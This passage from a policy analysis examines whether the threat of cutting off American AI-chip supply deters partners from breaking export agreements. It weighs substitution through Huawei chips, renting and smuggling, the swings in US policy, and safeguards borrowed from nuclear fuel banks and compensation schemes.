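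A supply cut-off threatens a large buyer more than a small one, because China could supply a small country even while short of chips itself. The chip partner's 50,000 chips a year, counted as H100s, equal about 6 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output. Beijing could decide to supply them for political reasons, whatever Chinese companies wanted. The Emirates would be much harder to supply. Their 2025 deal reportedly covered up to 500,000 chips a year, which would take 57 per cent of Huawei's output even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100.

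Chinese replacements would also cost more. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT, so matching one H100 would cost $40,000 in Ascends, compared with the $30,000 per chip assumed for the partner. At $40,000, each tranche leaves a company $0.4 billion ahead instead of $0.9 billion. A company that replaced its whole order with Ascends would lose more than half its profit, and Huawei's less mature software would probably increase the loss. The disadvantage could be smaller for running models, since a 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

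### Renting and smuggling

A government that wants computing power for its own use can rent it in another country. Renting everything it had planned to buy, at $2.35 an hour per chip, would cost about $0.9 billion more per tranche than owning the chips. Its loss from three missing tranches would fall from $6.0 billion to $2.2 billion. A company that rents out chips cannot replace missing ones this way, because it would pay the same rent that it charges.

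Stopping chip deliveries does not stop this renting. The November 2026 rule covers computing power for companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, so BIS would need a further measure to cover a partner it had just cut off. The rule's threshold of about 750 H100s applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Restricted customers, including Chinese companies, could therefore in principle rent smaller amounts at many unconnected sites. Matching 50,000 chips would take at least 67 sites, and a training job split among them would run badly.

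Smugglers can supply substantial numbers of chips. The Indian shipments to Russia in 2024 may have included nearly 8,900 AI chips, almost a fifth of the chip partner's yearly order. Chipmakers can also be a source. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

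### The loss with a low and a high replaceable share

These sources give rough limits on the share of each tranche that the partner could replace. The export shares below are assumptions because Huawei publishes no figures. The smuggled chips in the high case match the shipments to Russia.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its output that Huawei exports | 2% | 10% |
| Partner's share of those exports | One-fifth | One-quarter |
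| Chinese chips, as H100-equivalents | 3,500 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled American chips | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| Share of 50,000 chips replaced | 10% | About 60% |

The next table applies these shares to the earlier calculation of losses, with three tranches still to come. It uses the original $2 billion gain for the government and a $0.7 billion gain for the company, which is what a 20 per cent premium from an excluded customer would bring.

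| Share replaced | Company's loss | Chance of a cut-off needed to deter it | Government's loss | Chance of a cut-off needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 billion | 32% | $6.0 billion | 33% |
| 10% | $2.0 billion | 35% | $5.4 billion | 37% |
| 60% | $0.9 billion | 78% | $2.4 billion | 83% |

The low case barely changes the result. In the high case, the threat works only if the partner thinks a cut-off is very likely. The calculation treats a replacement chip as worth as much as the original, which makes the partner look better off after a cut-off than it would be, especially if it is a company that pays more for Ascends.

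A partner can also work out how much substitution it needs. If *L*₀ is its loss when it can replace nothing, and *s* is the share it can replace, the threat deters only while

*s* < 1 − *G* / (*p* × *L*₀).

If the chance of a cut-off is 50 per cent, the limit is 36 per cent for the company and 33 per cent for the government. A partner that could count on about 18,000 H100-equivalents a year from elsewhere would therefore not fear a cut-off enough to keep its promise. That is 2 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, so China could undermine an American threat to a small country long before it could compete with Nvidia worldwide.

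### What denial cost China, and what China built instead

China has been under American chip controls since October 2022. Its experience shows the harm of losing access but provides little evidence about deterrence, because the controls were not a penalty for breaking a promise and China had no agreed way to end them.

A shortage of computing power holds Chinese AI developers back. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip at the time performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*,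 Xu suggested that Chinese developers might not yet encounter the safety risks American laboratories report, because those laboratories have so much more computing power and Chinese models might not be powerful enough.

A complete cut-off would have hurt China more. Chinese companies could buy weaker Nvidia chips legally for much of the period, rent better ones abroad and obtain smuggled ones. Huawei's own chips also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI.

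Huawei has responded by connecting more of its weaker chips into one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips and draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, Tom's Hardware reports. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will hold 86 per cent of their home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*.

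Analysts disagree about how far this can go. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations called Huawei's weakness proof that the controls were working. Its middle estimate put Huawei's computing output at under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 1 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is closer to the Council's most aggressive scenario of 4 per cent, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

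SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's factories. It calculates that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027. Epoch AI's pessimism could still be justified, because dies are useless without memory. The important disagreement is over memory. *Escape Velocity*, from the technology consultancy Futurum, puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory one generation behind the best, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. If Futurum is right, Huawei could have far more chips to export by 2028 than the 2026 figures suggest.

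People also disagree about what the controls caused. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that a complete cut-off could speed up substitution, while limited sales of weaker chips would keep foreign competitors behind for longer. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Xu links Huawei's strategy to a refusal to let others decide whether China can buy chips. But the United States had restricted Huawei since 2019, and Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry, so some of the shift to Chinese chips would have happened without the 2022 controls.

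Beijing has also had a reason to exaggerate its independence. The Council thought Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H20 chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Any partner threatened with a cut-off has the same incentive, so an exporter should judge a partner's alternatives by the chips that partner can actually obtain.

Few smaller partners could build what Huawei has built, even in a decade, so being denied chips would hurt them more than it has hurt China. But they can now ask to buy from Huawei, which was a much weaker option in 2022.

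### What Washington would give up

Nvidia loses very little by cutting off a small buyer. The chip partner's 50,000 chips are under 1 per cent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. When chips are scarce, a cut-off hurts the partner more, but Nvidia loses even less because it can sell the chips to someone else.

An exporter has more to lose by cutting off a large market. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Gulf states offer investment as well as chip orders. According to Fudan University, the Emirates committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. Even 500,000 chips a year at $30,000 each would bring in only $15 billion. If a cut-off put a tenth of the promised investment at risk, the yearly amount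 at risk would roughly equal the lost chip sales.

Pledges of this size often shrink in practice, and the Commerce Department reportedly approved the first chips for the Emirates only after pressing them to fulfill theirs, according to Just Security. But because the investment would arrive over ten years, the Emirates could threaten to withhold it if the United States threatened to stop chip deliveries.

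The 2026 war with Iran also made a cut-off politically harder. The Emirates supported the American campaign and came under Iranian attack, so stopping their chips during the war would have meant punishing a partner for a breach while it was under fire. Just Security also reports that the Emirates' national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Donald Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Nobody has shown that this influenced the chip approvals, but a partner that believes it did will estimate a lower *p*.

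Disagreement within the government is another reason to doubt that it would act. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. Yet BIS would handle the licences and most of the evidence in any cut-off.

Congress, however, presses administrations to act. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of chip licences for China and planned hearings with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, called two of the approved buyers "fake companies", according to *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, an Attack of the Fanboy summary of New York Times and Washington Post reports. An administration that ignored a partner's breach could expect similar hearings.

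### Two years of reversals

American chip policy has changed direction several times since the start of 2025.

| Date | Decision | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide and limits that vary by country | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department abandons the rule without having enforced it | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | Looser |
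| March 2026 | The administration withdraws a draft rule that would have tied licences to the size of the order | Looser |
| July 2026 | BIS opens licence-free trade to approved Emirati buyers | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China | Tighter |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department agrees to authorise 300,000 chips for Qatar | Looser |

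The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule on the eve of Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. For projects using more than 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, a draft rule from early 2026 would have required security guarantees from the host government and matching investment in American AI, according to Fudan University. Bloomberg described the draft on 5 March, chipmakers' shares fell, and a government website listed it as withdrawn by 13 March.

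The H200 reversal was stranger because Nvidia itself made it. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though they are listed in the records as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in its third quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced without saying why that shipments had ended, so Chinese buyers lost their supply despite valid American licences (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

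Six days later the Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal, under which it will authorise up to 100,000 advanced chips for QAI, the state's AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-run data centres in Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The deal includes rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which BIS will monitor. The total is more than eight times the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for each of the Saudi and Emirati companies in 2025, as Joseph Wilkins of the Wall Street Journal also notes. The announcement specifies no penalty for a breach.

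None of these decisions was a public response to a breach by a particular partner. Several followed a presidential visit, a trade negotiation or a fall in share prices. A partner would therefore find little in this record to help it predict whether breaking its promises would affect its supply.

### Whether unpredictability strengthens the threat

A defender of this record could reply that frequent rule changes make a cut-off more believable, since a government that has surprised its own chipmakers would hardly hesitate to surprise a foreign buyer. In November, Nvidia reportedly stopped orders across four countries within days of a new rule.

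The reply is right that this record raises *p*, the chance that a partner loses its supply if it cheats, but the record also raises *q*, the chance that a partner loses its supply without having done anything wrong. Unpredictability strengthens the threat only if it raises *p* more than *q*. Suppose it adds 30 percentage points to both, so that *p* rises from 20 to 50 per cent and *q* from zero to 30, leaving the gap at 20 points. For a company that stands to lose $2.2 billion, the extra expected loss from cheating is $0.44 billion in both cases, too small to deter a gain of $0.7 billion.

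Reversals also shorten cut-offs. The software suspension of 2025 ended after 40 days, and five of the eight decisions in the table loosened supply. If the company expects to lose only one tranche before Washington restores supply, its loss from a cut-off is $0.8 billion instead of $2.2 billion. It would then keep its promise only if it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 88 per cent. Although frequent changes make a cut-off more believable, they also make it seem likely to be short.

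### Rewarding a partner that keeps its promises

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a threat needs a matching assurance. An exporter that threatens a cut-off must also assure partners that it will keep supplying them if they comply, and every cut-off for a reason other than non-compliance weakens that assurance.

Brazil's response to American enrichment policy shows what such a loss of trust can lead to. When the Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974, it also made some signed contracts conditional, including contracts for Brazilian reactors, although Brazil had broken no promise. In 1975 Brazil ordered reactors from West Germany in a package that included enrichment and reprocessing technology, the two technologies Washington most wanted to keep from spreading.

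The closure gave customers a reason to support America's competitors, but it did not create those competitors by itself, since Urenco's founders had already agreed to build their plants.

Chip buyers are already looking for alternatives. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre for the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum-computing company Pasqal. According to Just Security, both investments reflect a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. But neither gives the Gulf a new source of AI chips. Most countries had access to a rival enrichment service within a few years of 1974, whereas Huawei may trail Nvidia for the rest of this decade. An exporter that cuts off chips too freely will therefore lose customers more slowly than a nuclear fuel exporter would, but it will take longer to notice the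 damage.

Washington can keep partners dependent by restricting their use of other suppliers. Fudan University notes that the conditions for the Emirates to buy American chips included removing Huawei equipment. Removing it makes a later switch to Huawei slower, so a cut-off would hurt the buyer more. It also makes an honest partner more vulnerable to an undeserved cut-off, so the partner will want a stronger assurance in return.

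### What a chip guarantee could borrow from fuel banks

Nuclear suppliers faced this problem and set up fuel banks, which are reserves for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. In 2019 the IAEA filled one in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for a full core in one of the fuel partner's reactors. A country can apply if its supply has broken down and it cannot buy on the open market. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with no unresolved questions about its compliance, and it pays the market price, which the IAEA uses to restock. Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk. Britain promises in advance not to block its enrichment companies' exports to a country that meets the conditions, rather than keeping a stockpile.

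Chips are poorly suited to stockpiling. Uranium keeps its value for decades in a steel cylinder, but 50,000 stored chips would cost $1.5 billion and fall behind the newest chips in a few years. Exporters could instead reserve computing power in data centres in several countries. The operators would rent it to ordinary customers until a partner whose supply had been cut off needed it, so most of the capacity would pay for itself.

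The British model is easier to copy. Washington could issue licences for several years of chips and agree to revoke them only for breaches listed in the agreement. It would have to make the promise itself, because American rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS would also have to give up its freedom to revoke that partner's licences without notice or fault.

The rule that only countries in good standing can draw on the fuel bank matters just as much, because a guarantee that also protected a partner after a breach would remove the threat of a cut-off. The 2007 nuclear agreement with India came close to this. It committed the United States to support a strategic reserve of fuel for India's reactors against any disruption of supply, and critics objected that the reserve could protect India from the effects of a cut-off after another nuclear test. Congress had said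 in 2006 that any reserve should match the reactors' reasonable operating needs. A chip guarantee could contain a similar limit, such as one year's tranche.

Someone also has to decide whether the partner is in good standing. The IAEA does this for fuel, with inspectors and decades of records, but chips have no equivalent. A panel chosen by both governments could make that decision for chips if the exporter agreed in advance to accept its findings.

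The exporter could also pay compensation when it cuts off a partner that has done nothing wrong. If the payment is *C*, the extra expected loss from cheating becomes

*p* × *L* − *q* × (*L* − *C*).

Suppose a cut-off would lose the company $2.2 billion, and the chance of one is 50 per cent if it cheats (*p*) and 20 per cent if it doesn't (*q*). Without compensation, cheating adds $0.66 billion to the company's expected loss. That is less than the $0.7 billion it gains by cheating, so it cheats. If compensation covered half the loss from an undeserved cut-off, cheating would add $0.88 billion and the company would keep its promise. Compensation might also lower *q*, because an exporter that had to pay for undeserved cut-offs would order fewer of them. A third party should hold the money, since a government that has just broken its promise to supply chips might also break a promise to pay compensation.
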